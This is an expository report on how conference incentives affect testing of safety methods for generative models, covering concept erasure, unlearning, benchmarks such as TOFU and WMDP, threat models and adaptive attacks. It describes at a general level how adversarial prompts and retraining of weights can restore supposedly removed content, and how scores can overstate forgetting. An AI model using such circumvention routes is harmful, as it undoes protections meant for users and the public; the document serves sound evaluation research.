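# How Publication Incentives Shape Research on Generative Model Safety

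## The safeguards, their tests and how papers get published

Generative models are machine learning systems trained on very large collections of existing material to produce new text, images, sound or video. Some of that material is private, copyrighted or harmful, and a trained model can reproduce it or make more like it. Computer scientists have proposed many methods for preventing this, a large number of them in short papers at annual conferences. Other researchers have since tested some of these methods and still obtained the unwanted content. Their results raise the questions of how well the original papers tested their methods and whether the rewards for publishing help explain the weak tests. Answering these questions requires some terms from security research and some knowledge of how conferences choose papers.

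### What each safeguard changes

Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, style or kind of content. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a village at night in the style of Van Gogh, and the altered model returns a village at night that looks nothing like his work.

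In Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise and uses those numbers to guide it as it removes a little noise at each step, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. Many erasure methods adjust the denoising network's weights, the numbers set during training, until its prediction for "Van Gogh" matches what the original network predicted for a blander word such as "artist". In symbols, researchers look for new weights θ that minimise ‖Φ_θ(z_t, c_erase) − Φ_0(z_t, c_target)‖², where Φ_0 is the original network, Φ_θ the altered one, z_t the noisy picture at step t, and the two c terms the encoded words. Other methods solve for new weights in a single calculation, or leave the weights alone and steer the generation while it runs. In its basic form, the formula covers only the words that the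 researchers chose to erase, not other descriptions that might lead to the same picture.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Suppose a language model can recite a private person's home address because a web page in its training data included it. After unlearning, the model should no longer be able to answer questions about the address, but should still answer questions about the town. Researchers call the first group of questions the forget set and the second the retain set.

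By the classical standard, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is close to one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, explain that researchers seldom apply this standard to generative models because retraining is too expensive and information can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact text has been removed. They prefer to test whether the model still produces the content. Papers differ on which of these standards they mean by success, and the difference matters because a model can stop giving an answer and still contain the information.

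Filtering means removing or blocking unwanted material in the training data, the prompt or the output. A company that makes a drawing app for schools could delete gory pictures from its training data, refuse a pupil's prompt for a bloody battle before it reaches the model, or check the finished picture and withhold it if it is gory. Filters on prompts and outputs don't change the model, so anyone with the weights can run it without those filters.

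The labels overlap in practice. Feng and colleagues count the removal of an artistic style as unlearning. Kim and Qi contrast erasure with external filtering, but their list of erasure methods includes some that detect or rewrite suspicious prompts. "Safeguard" is a convenient word for all three kinds of method.

### The plan of a methods paper

Papers that propose a safeguard tend to follow the same plan. They sort earlier methods into groups, name a failing in each group, and present the failings together as a gap. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, is a clear example. It says that methods which alter the link between words and picture still let the concept return under similar or adversarial wording, and that methods which calculate new weights directly "fail to generalize to concealed or adversarial prompts". It also says that most benchmarks rarely check whether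 the model can still draw things that merely resemble the erased concept. "Motivated by these gaps", it proposes a new method called TICoE, which uses images as well as text to define what to erase. It claims that TICoE "achieves faithful concept removal while maintaining generation fidelity".

*TEA* (2026), another erasure paper, instead divides much the same literature by whether a method retrains the model. Retraining gives lasting erasure but takes a lot of computing and may spoil unrelated pictures, while methods that avoid it remain open to adversarial prompts. Both papers report that clever wording has defeated earlier safeguards, and both use this as part of their case for a new one.

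The experiments and a results table follow the method. The table has a row for each earlier method and one for the new method, with columns for how much unwanted content still appears and how well the model does everything else. The authors claim an improvement if their own row has the best figures. This plan is reasonable in itself, since comparison with earlier work is how a field finds out which ideas help. But it relies heavily on the column for unwanted content, and the authors decide which tests go into that column.

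### Attackers, access and a near-zero score

Choosing those tests properly starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. Much of the thinking on threat models comes from older work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of safety tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because nobody has settled what would count against it.

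Attackers' access to a model varies. A customer of an online chatbot can only send queries and read the answers, which security researchers call black-box access. Some services also return the model's probabilities or cap the number of queries. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can inspect the weights, change them and train the model further. This full access is usually called white-box, though the term also implies that the attacker knows how the safeguard works. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that even attackers who can only send queries have that knowledge. They take the principle from cryptography, where designers may keep a replaceable key secret but should expect the method itself to become public.

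A static test uses prompts or attacks fixed before the safeguard was designed. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular safeguard and adjusted to defeat it. Researchers report the results of both as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted content.

Even a simple success rate depends on how one counts. Suppose that three attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 forbidden requests, with no overlap. Each attack has a success rate of 20%, but a person who tries all three succeeds on 60 of the 100. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a request as broken if any attack breaks it.

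The following table is invented. It compares a new safeguard for an image generator with two earlier ones.

| Model | Unwanted content, 500 fixed prompts | Unwanted content, older published attack | Ordinary requests drawn well | Unwanted content, attacker who knows the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 92% | 96% | 90% | not measured |
| Earlier method A | 18% | 61% | 88% | not measured |
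| Earlier method B | 9% | 44% | 81% | not measured |
| New method | 1% | 3% | 87% | not measured |

The new method is a large advance on these tests. The table's second column reports an attack, but that attack predates the new method and wasn't designed against it, so the column is a static test just like the first. An informed attacker can always use the older attack, so their success rate against the new method is at least 3%. It could be 4% or 95%, and the other columns cannot narrow that down. They also cannot settle the ranking, since method B might hold up better than the new method when each faces an attack designed for it. Without the last column, the table would have looked complete.

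The gap can be wide because a safeguard may defeat an attack without removing the weakness behind it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of gradient masking. Many attacks on classifiers use the model's gradients to find the small change to the input that will have the most effect. Some defences scramble the gradients, so the standard attack fails, but the harmful inputs still exist and an attacker who notices can find them another way. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

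If a school wants to know how often its drawing app will show gore to pupils who are not looking for it, a large and varied set of ordinary prompts is a sensible test, and the average is the right figure to report. But authors go wrong when they treat that average as evidence about people who are trying to get gore.

### Why "no attack works" is the harder claim

One repeatable demonstration is enough to show that an attack works, but a claim that a safeguard holds covers every attack within the threat model, including those nobody has thought of yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

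Feng and colleagues define the difference mathematically. Their basic measure of risk is the average degree to which the target content is present in a model's responses to prompts drawn from a standard distribution. Their robust measure takes the same average under each permitted transformation of the prompts, such as paraphrase, and keeps the highest value (strictly, the supremum). Researchers can estimate an average from a sample, but for a maximum over a huge set, each attack they try gives only a lower limit, and the true value may be far above the highest they have found.

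Larger samples give only limited assurance. If none of 500 random prompts produces unwanted content, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of the same kind is no higher than about 0.6%, but this gives no assurance about other kinds of prompts. Random testing can also miss rare failures of the kind it covers. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An attacker doesn't sample at random and may find such a fault directly.

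A failed attack may also mean either that the safeguard is sound or that the attacker made a mistake or gave up early. Designers who have spent months on a method have good reason to favour the first explanation, so Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their mindset and try as hard as they can to break their own work. This is difficult, which is one reason a re-test, a new evaluation of a published safeguard, carries more weight when other people do it. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but the proofs available for classifiers in 2019 generally covered only specific examples and small changes to them.

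Researchers who attack a safeguard should judge it against the claim its designers made. If the designers claim safety only against people who send queries, removing the safeguard by retraining the weights reveals an important limit on its usefulness but does not refute the claim. A narrow threat model therefore makes a claim easier to defend but less informative for anyone whose attackers have more access.

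### From submission to acceptance

Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but in much of computing they prefer conferences. The top machine learning conferences include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each held once a year. The 2026 NeurIPS rules show how the publication process works.

NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) limits the main text of an anonymous submission to nine pages. It allows appendices of any length, but reviewers need not read supplementary material. An adaptive attack therefore competes with the method, the comparisons and the pictures for space in the main text. The conference encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. Authors also choose a contribution type. One option is "Negative Results", for papers that mainly contribute an understanding of a negative result, with a note that the bar "is expected to be high".

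Several other researchers then review the paper. They mark its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall score from 1 to 6. Weak testing counts against a paper but doesn't rule out acceptance. In the handbook, an overall score of 4, or borderline accept, means a technically solid paper whose merits outweigh faults such as "limited evaluation". An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, leads the discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs and then program chairs oversee the result.

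NeurIPS's review schedule is tight. *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) gives the timeline, which the main track shares. Reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June. Authors received the reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to reply, followed by another week of discussion. Decisions came on 24 September. If a reviewer asked for an adaptive attack, authors had five days to design it, run it and write it up before their first reply was due. They could report new results in that reply but could not revise the paper, and the original submission remained the basis for the recommendation.

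In 2026 NeurIPS also had area chairs write a short assessment before authors replied to their reviews. The conference's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says this is usually a list of the concerns that could decide the outcome, such as a doubtful proof or a missing comparison with an earlier method. Authors don't need to worry about concerns that aren't on the list, which spares them pointless experiments. But it also means that if nobody has asked for an adaptive attack by late July, authors have little reason to add one.

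Researchers seldom abandon a paper after it is rejected. In *Position*, a proposal for rewarding good reviewing, Zhong (2026) points out that authors face "essentially no immediate downside" if they submit unready work or keep resubmitting a rejected paper to other conferences. Some rejections also have little to do with content, since venues have room for only so many presentations and may reject borderline papers for that reason alone.

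### What an accepted paper is worth

Some doctoral students must have a paper accepted to earn their degree. Florida State University's computer science department requires one in a conference or journal above a set rank, with the student as primary author. Under Lanzhou University's *Graduation Requirements*, a doctoral candidate can qualify with one paper in a top-class venue or three in the class below. Acceptance satisfies these rules, whatever later happens to the method in the paper. KAIST, a South Korean university, abolished the publication requirement in its School of Computing for doctoral students admitted from 2022.

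Employers also look for papers. In its advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Information Quality*, Google DeepMind asks for a strong publication record at top venues such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, written for the Computing Research Association, a North American body, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) call a venue's standing a "useful, but not definitive" sign of a paper's impact and urge university committees to judge quality over quantity. They concede that there are now too many publications for some evaluators to read a candidate's work in full, so these evaluators rely more on counting papers. They suspect that this counting contributes to the publication of small, incremental results. *Position* (2025), a critique of the current AI conference model, puts output at more than 4.5 papers a year for each AI faculty member,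 twice the figure of a decade earlier.

The evidence on grants is thinner. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), a study of growth in computer science publishing, warns that rising average paper counts do not by themselves justify higher expectations "in hiring and funding decisions". The warning implies that funders consider publication records, but it does not show how much a paper improves the chance of a grant.

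## What the papers test on: counts of benchmarks, models and threat models

Several research groups have surveyed papers to see which tests they use. The counts are fairly good for unlearning in language models. For image generators, the evidence is little more than one team's remark and several recent papers that support it. Nobody appears to have counted how often papers in either field include an adaptive attack.

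### Five benchmarks for unlearning

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models. About 59 of them (82%) measured success with a forget set and a retain set. The top five benchmarks (fixed test sets that many researchers share) made up nearly half of all the evaluations, and two of these, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers. Papers that used one of the top five received over 80% of the whole group's citations.

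The 72 papers are the 2024 entries in Awesome LLM Unlearning, a public list on GitHub, as of late September that year. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the curators' choices may bias the result. Curators probably find papers that use well-known benchmarks more easily than papers that use their own tests, which would raise the figures. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers over 180 papers, but it takes some of them from the same list, so it isn't fully independent. It compares 18 benchmarks, so researchers have plenty of alternatives to the top five, even if some appeared too late for papers written in early 2024.

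The citation figure warrants more caution than the others. The papers that introduced TOFU and WMDP are also from 2024, and both report tests on their own benchmark's questions. If the count includes these two papers, every later paper that cites TOFU only as its benchmark adds to the 80%.

TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Its creators supply a version of Meta's language model Llama 2 that they trained further on these answers. The task is to make the model forget two, ten or twenty of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). The main score, the truth ratio, measures how likely the true answer still is under the model relative to other answers. Because the authors are invented, researchers can also train a copy of the model without the data to be forgotten, and so apply the classical standard of unlearning with little compute. But the model learned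 these facts from tidy question-and-answer pairs in a short final round of training, whereas a real person's address may be scattered across a huge training set in many forms.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could help someone cause serious harm. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), an unlearning paper, points out that Zephyr-7B, a model often used with WMDP, learned this material during its general training, so nobody has to teach it first. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. In the benchmark's original results, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% after unlearning with RMU, a method introduced in the same paper as WMDP. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam that serves as the retain set, fell only from 58.1%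 to 57.1%. After unlearning, the model picked the right biology option only a little more often than by guessing, but these scores don't show whether it could still explain the answer in its own words.

Who's Harry Potter, from 2023, has 300 questions about the book series. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 5, and standard tests of language and reasoning check whether the model's other abilities are intact. The other two in the top five are TDEC, a set of 20,000 passages that are easy to extract from models trained on them, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for training safer chatbots.

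The same benchmarks still appear in papers two years later. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), from September, uses TOFU and MUSE, a slightly newer benchmark. MUSE tests whether a model that has been made to forget books or news articles can still recite them, answer questions about them or reveal that they were in its training data. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), from October, and *Forget What Comes Next*, from November, use TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Three papers are too few to show how common this is in 2026.

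### A 2022 image generator and a fish

For concept erasure, the closest thing to a count is a remark by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, that Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, is "the most widely used backbone" in earlier studies. Papers from the second half of 2026 still rely on it. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) uses it for its main results on nudity, and *VisualErase* (2026) uses it to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style and the singer Taylor Swift. These too are examples, not a representative sample. Several papers also test newer generators. *TEA* includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, a more recent generator of a different design, and *Uni-AdaVD* includes two video generators.

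The erased concepts vary even less between papers than the models do. Zhang and colleagues erase ten object classes found in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: tench, English springer (a breed of dog), church, parachute, golf ball, French horn, chain saw, gas pump, garbage truck and cassette player. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses nine of these, with airliner in place of gas pump. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses church, garbage truck, parachute and tench. All three papers also erase Van Gogh, and the last two erase nudity.

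Few companies are likely to have a pressing reason to stop a model from drawing a tench, a freshwater fish. Researchers use it because an ordinary image classifier already recognises it, so they can score thousands of pictures without looking at them. Nudity and artists' styles are real concerns for companies, although the work of Van Gogh, whose style is used in tests, is long out of copyright. Objects such as the tench are convenient stand-ins for harmful or protected content, but success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on concepts with unclear boundaries, such as gore or harassment.

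Results on one generator may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with UCE, an older one that also calculates new weights directly. After UCE had erased each of ten objects, a classifier still recognised the object in an average of 7.8% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 23.9% from FLUX. The rate rose from 4% to 63% for churches and from 6% to 73% for gas pumps, while Zhang and colleagues' method stayed at about 1% on both generators. The generator wasn't the only difference, because on FLUX the team applied both methods to another part of the network.

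Results differ less between closely related models. When *Beyond Text Prompts* erased guns from three versions of Stable Diffusion, one published attack succeeded on 10% of attempts with version 1.4, 2% with version 1.5 and 4% with version 2.0.

### A different set of 72 papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked beyond benchmarks and models for nine other pitfalls in research on language models and security. Their sample also happens to contain 72 papers, but these come from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with none from machine learning conferences. Nearly half of the papers use language models as tools, for instance to find bugs in code, and only 14 fall under generative AI safety.

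Fifteen researchers read the papers. Two of them assessed each paper using written guidelines, without seeing each other's verdicts, and then discussed their disagreements. A larger group settled the remaining disagreements. For each pitfall, the researchers recorded whether it was present, partly present, likely present, absent, irrelevant or impossible to judge, and whether the paper discussed it.

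All 72 papers had at least one of the nine pitfalls, fully or partly. With nine possible pitfalls, it is fairly easy to have at least one, and the most common was present in 62 papers, where the identification of the exact model version was missing or incomplete. This is a real fault because results can differ greatly between versions. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same 1,000 attack attempts against two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate was 4.6% for one and 16.1% for the other. But the omission mainly stops other people from repeating an experiment, and doesn't by itself make the reported result wrong. The safety papers had on average about 20% of the nine pitfalls, or a little under two each, which put them in the middle of the six topics.

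Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were present or likely, and none mentioned the problem of unclear model versions. Evertz and colleagues infer that most pitfalls go unrecognised, though authors might also leave out a weakness they recognise because they are short of space or worried about reviewers.

One of the nine pitfalls, which Evertz and colleagues call the surrogate fallacy, is directly relevant to the reliance on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers commit it when they test some models and then draw conclusions about others, often larger ones, without checking. Evertz and colleagues found it in 47% of the papers. None of the nine pitfalls concerns missing threat models or adaptive attacks.

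### Who states a threat model, and who tries to break the method

Thaker and colleagues say that most unlearning papers do not state a threat model, but they give no figure. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) credits an earlier review with being among the first to assess threat models for unlearning tests, which suggests that even discussion of the subject is recent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *PrivUn* that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP all assume a passive attacker who only observes the model's output. A researcher who runs one of these benchmarks unmodified therefore adopts a weak threat model, perhaps without noticing.

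Thaker and colleagues suggest that a paper should specify, among other things, the attacker's access to the model, the kinds of prompts the attacker may send, and whether the attacker might have kept a copy of the model from before the unlearning. Comparing the two versions could expose what was removed.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) follows this advice and describes two attackers. One has only black-box access. The other downloads the unlearned model and trains it on a small part of the forget set, but has no copy of the model from before unlearning. Readers can therefore tell which failures would count against the method.

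*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) counts adaptive attacks in a neighbouring field, defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger. Of the 183 papers it reviewed, about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The share was 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures contradict the paper's own introduction, which says that such tests almost never happen. The gap between conferences may reflect stricter reviewers at security venues, or researchers with better tests may prefer to submit there. Backdoor research also has an equivalent of Stable Diffusion 1.4, since over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two old collections of tiny pictures.

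The other attempt covers language models that companies sell as online services. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 defences by whether their designers had run a full adaptive attack, a partial one or none. The 50 include cryptographic and hardware protections, and the review leaves out safety work on open-weight models that depends on changing the weights, so it can't supply a rate for unlearning or erasure. Such a count would also be hard to make. When two of the researchers separately coded 30 studies, they agreed less about adaptive attacks than about anything else they recorded, with an agreement score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

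In some recent safeguard papers, it is hard to decide whether the attacks count as adaptive. *Not All Change Is Damage* includes attacks that retrain the unlearned model, either on the forgotten material or on harmless instructions, to see whether the knowledge returns. *UnlearningSoup* runs a similar test and reports that retraining is a much stronger attack than clever prompts. *VisualErase* uses at least seven published attacks on erased image generators. These tests go well beyond a fixed list of questions, and an attack that retrains the weights does respond to the particular model. But a researcher can run a published attack without adjusting it to the new safeguard, and readers might disagree about whether that is partially adaptive or not adaptive at all.

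So for erasure and unlearning, the evidence that adaptive attacks are rare is the judgement of people who know the literature. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, takes a similar view of academic research on defences in general, also without a count. These judgements are some evidence, but the researchers who made them were arguing for better tests and so had a reason to stress what was missing.

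A precise figure would also leave open whether the safeguards work, since a method that nobody has seriously attacked may still be sound.

### The case for reusing tests, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues say they chose their ten objects so that readers could compare the results with earlier ones, which is a good reason. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) criticizes the opposite habit, in which each erasure study uses its own test and nobody can rank the methods. It also notes that some erasure benchmarks appeared in the same papers as new erasure methods. Authors who introduce both have more room to pick a test that suits them than authors who use someone else's.

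A shared model also makes large comparisons practical. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) ran 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the settings that the original papers recommended. On a newer model, somebody would have had to find new settings for each method, and a poor result might have been due to the settings rather than the method. Some methods don't work on newer models at all. Zhang and colleagues dropped three of their four comparison methods when they switched to FLUX because these didn't fit its design. An author who leaves the old model may therefore lose most of the rows in the results table. Old models are also cheap to run. The same team timed its experiments on a single gaming graphics card.

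But published figures can be less comparable than they look, because papers may use different tests under the same name. Many erasure papers measure nudity with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. *Beyond Text Prompts* and *Uni-AdaVD* count a detection when the program is at least 60% confident, while *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* sets the threshold at 45%. *Beyond Text Prompts* also counts bare feet and armpits as nudity. *VisualErase* reports that NudeNet often flags pictures that are censored or not explicit, and uses a different procedure. Even Zhang and colleagues, who kept the ten objects for the sake of comparison, count only the classifier's top prediction, whereas an earlier study accepted any of its top five.

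A benchmark's code can cause the same problem. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks for language models, released between late 2022 and late 2024. These cover attacks on chatbots and false statements by models, not unlearning. Two researchers tried to run each one, with a limit of four hours for setup and repairs. Only 39%, about 12 of the 31, ran as supplied. Roughly nine more ran after repairs, three would not run, and the other seven had no public code. If each team makes its own repairs, two papers that report the same benchmark may have run slightly different versions of it. Only 6% of the benchmarks came with ethical guidance, though some contained harmful material.

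*OpenUnlearning* (2025) offers one remedy, a shared codebase for running TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. It also adds paraphrased questions and further measures of what a model has retained. These additions make the benchmarks more demanding, but scores on the extended version of TOFU are not fully comparable with those from 2024.

The more serious problem is that researchers can start designing methods to suit the benchmark. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, finds no benchmark inherently better than the others and warns that relying heavily on any one of them encourages this. The risk is greatest when a claim rests on a single benchmark. Thaker and colleagues name four papers that evaluated unlearning only on WMDP, despite a warning from the benchmark's creators. A familiar benchmark does little harm when used alongside others, and it helps readers compare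 a new method with existing ones. But it is a poor basis for claims about attackers, who have no reason to keep to its questions.

Why authors choose particular tests is harder to establish. Chu and colleagues looked for features associated with a benchmark's popularity, using citations per day as a rough measure of use. Benchmarks with working code had more citations than those with no public code, but tidier code made no detectable difference. Popularity also correlated with the best-known author's h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Chu and colleagues say they can't tell whether researchers follow famous names or famous researchers produce better benchmarks.

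Thaker and colleagues say that pressure to publish quickly may encourage authors to fit their methods to the test, but they offer no evidence. Counts of benchmarks can't provide any, because authors could have reported only TOFU either to make a fair comparison or because they knew their method would do badly on other benchmarks. To find out which, someone would have to interview the authors or find records of experiments they ran but didn't report.

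## What the papers claim: gaps closed, knowledge removed

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score on WMDP to 27%, close to guessing. The researchers could report only the score, or they could write that the model has forgotten the material or that the dangerous knowledge is gone. Whether the score supports the stronger wording depends on what "unlearning" means, which researchers disagree about.

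### The retraining standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper from the ICML conference, write the strict meaning as a formula. Let D be the training data, F the part to delete and R the rest. Retraining from scratch on R gives a model Θ_R, while unlearning F from the original model gives Θ′. Chance affects both, for instance through the order in which a model sees its training data, so the formula compares two distributions of possible models:

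Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here 𝓛 stands for "the distribution of", Dist measures the distance between two distributions, and τ is the largest distance allowed. If the distance is zero, the unlearning is exact. Researchers can measure the distance between the models' weights or between their answers.

A common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any property a model might have, the probability that Θ′ has it must be at most e^ε times the probability that Θ_R has it, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and 1% of retrained models would recite a certain person's address, then between about 0.9% and 1.1% of unlearned models must recite it.

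An unlearning method that always stops the model from reciting the address would fail this test, because the strict standard requires the model that would have existed without the deleted data, and that model might know the address from another web page. The standard can also require more than preventing the model from reciting the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If that training made the model better at mathematics in general, unlearning must remove the improvement, even if the model can no longer reproduce any of the solutions.

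### One word for several jobs

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for this standard, and complain that papers on language models also use the word for refusal, suppression and editing. For the address, refusal means training the model to reply that it doesn't know, suppression means making the original wording less likely, and editing means putting a different address in its place. Some methods, such as RMU, instead scramble the model's internal representation of the topic, and others filter the output without changing the weights. Any of these can lower the score on a forget set. If a benchmark counts only missing answers, methods designed to block answers have an advantage over methods that try to match a retrained model.

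Complaints of this kind predate most research on unlearning in language models. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised machine learning researchers for using established technical terms in new, looser senses.

But it isn't obvious which sense should keep the word "unlearning". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, would call the strict version "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the researchers may have only some examples. In their example, the pictures to be deleted include two circles, but many other circles remain in the training set. A model retrained on the remaining pictures would still recognise circles, which is a success for untraining but a failure if the aim was to remove circles. The two aims also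 need different tests. Checking whether an attacker can tell that particular examples were in the training data makes sense for untraining, but a model could pass that test and still recognise circles.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that shared terms would help researchers carry findings from one paper to another, in answer to the objection that each paper need only state its goal. Yoon and colleagues accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" as a compromise, as long as the qualifier also settles what counts as evidence. Since the two groups would give "unlearning" alone nearly opposite meanings, the compromise seems more likely to catch on than either proposal. A broad meaning is also useful to a company that only wants its chatbot to keep an address private and so does not need a retrained model, but problems arise when a paper states one goal and tests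 another.

The strict standard is expensive to apply because it requires retraining, and Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that matching a retrained model also faces obstacles in principle. Yoon and colleagues don't expect every team to retrain a large model, but they ask those who can't to name a substitute and explain what it approximates.

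### Deletion, suppression and the law

The meaning of unlearning matters when a company relies on it to comply with a law. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a NeurIPS position paper by computer scientists and legal scholars, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing the effect of training data from suppressing unwanted output, and argue that neither can substitute for the other. If a law requires a company to remove someone's data from a model, hiding the data from users would probably not be enough.

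Removing material from the training data may not stop a model from producing it. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something that looks like him, because people had shared their own photographs of him, for example from Disney World. Deleting every picture that might teach a model about the character would mean deciding whether holiday photos, costumes and other cartoon mice also need to go.

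Cooper and colleagues describe three further mismatches. First, removing information from a model doesn't keep it out of the model's outputs, because a user can put it in the prompt and let the model reason from it. Second, controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what people do with them. A harmless detail about one chemical reaction may be all that someone with the rest of a recipe needs. Third, both removal and suppression have side effects. A method that stops a model from drawing Spider-Man will probably also stop parodies, which copyright law may allow.

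Cooper and colleagues don't dismiss unlearning, and they think suppression is often what people want. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. A company with a similar duty might find suppression adequate. Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to test a method against a particular law and its exceptions before claiming that it helps with compliance. Their argument rests on definitions and examples, so it shows how a claim can go wrong but not how many papers make the mistake.

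### How caveats disappear

The creators of the main benchmarks were fairly careful about what the scores meant. WMDP warns that testing on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Who's Harry Potter says its approach "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information". TOFU says it does not cover every scenario. Thaker and colleagues, who collected these warnings, say that most papers using the benchmarks still cite them uncritically as measures of success, though they give four examples and no count. They also criticize the warnings for urging caution without explaining what readers can safely conclude.

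A paper can turn a test score into a claim about forgotten knowledge in a single sentence. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) states that lower accuracy on WMDP "implies more successful forgetting". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes accuracy as reflecting whether the model "has truly forgotten" the sensitive knowledge. But a model may also choose wrong options because it was trained to avoid the right ones. Both phrases come from technical descriptions of the metric, where researchers are unlikely to be promoting their work, so habit may explain the wording better than a wish to impress reviewers.

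Papers that use or describe the TOFU benchmark sometimes leave out the retrained model. The benchmark's main test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a retrained one and gives a p-value. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success because it means the test found no significant difference between the two models. Yoon and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 that used TOFU without the retrained model and judged forgetting by whether the original answers had disappeared. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the p-value as a comparison with the original model. A high p-value would then indicate failure, because unlearning would have made no detectable difference.

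Other papers keep the caveat, which takes very little space. *SAUL* (2026) describes its low WMDP scores as "benchmark-level forgetting". *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that retraining the model used with WMDP is infeasible, so it uses the 25% expected from guessing in place of a retrained model's score. It adds that a retrained model would probably score at least 25%.

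### Which gap, and who measured it

Many papers promise to close or bridge a gap, and the phrase can mean quite different things. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for a gap in design. They say earlier methods chose which weights to change and how to remove knowledge from them in two separate steps, and that nobody had properly joined the two. A new method can close a gap like this even if it works no better than earlier ones. *Beyond Text Prompts* similarly defined its gap by the failings of earlier erasure methods, and both papers supplied the method that fills the gap they defined.

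A gap in performance is easier to check, but it depends on how well the authors ran the competing methods. *SAUL* handles this carefully by tuning every method until their average WMDP accuracies were within half a percentage point, and only then comparing their scores on MMLU, the broad exam. Its method scored 54.2%, about the same as the 54.0% of a rival called BLUR, while the weakest rival scored 41.4%. The paper also warns that the methods differ in several parts, so the largest difference cannot be attributed to SAUL's new component alone.

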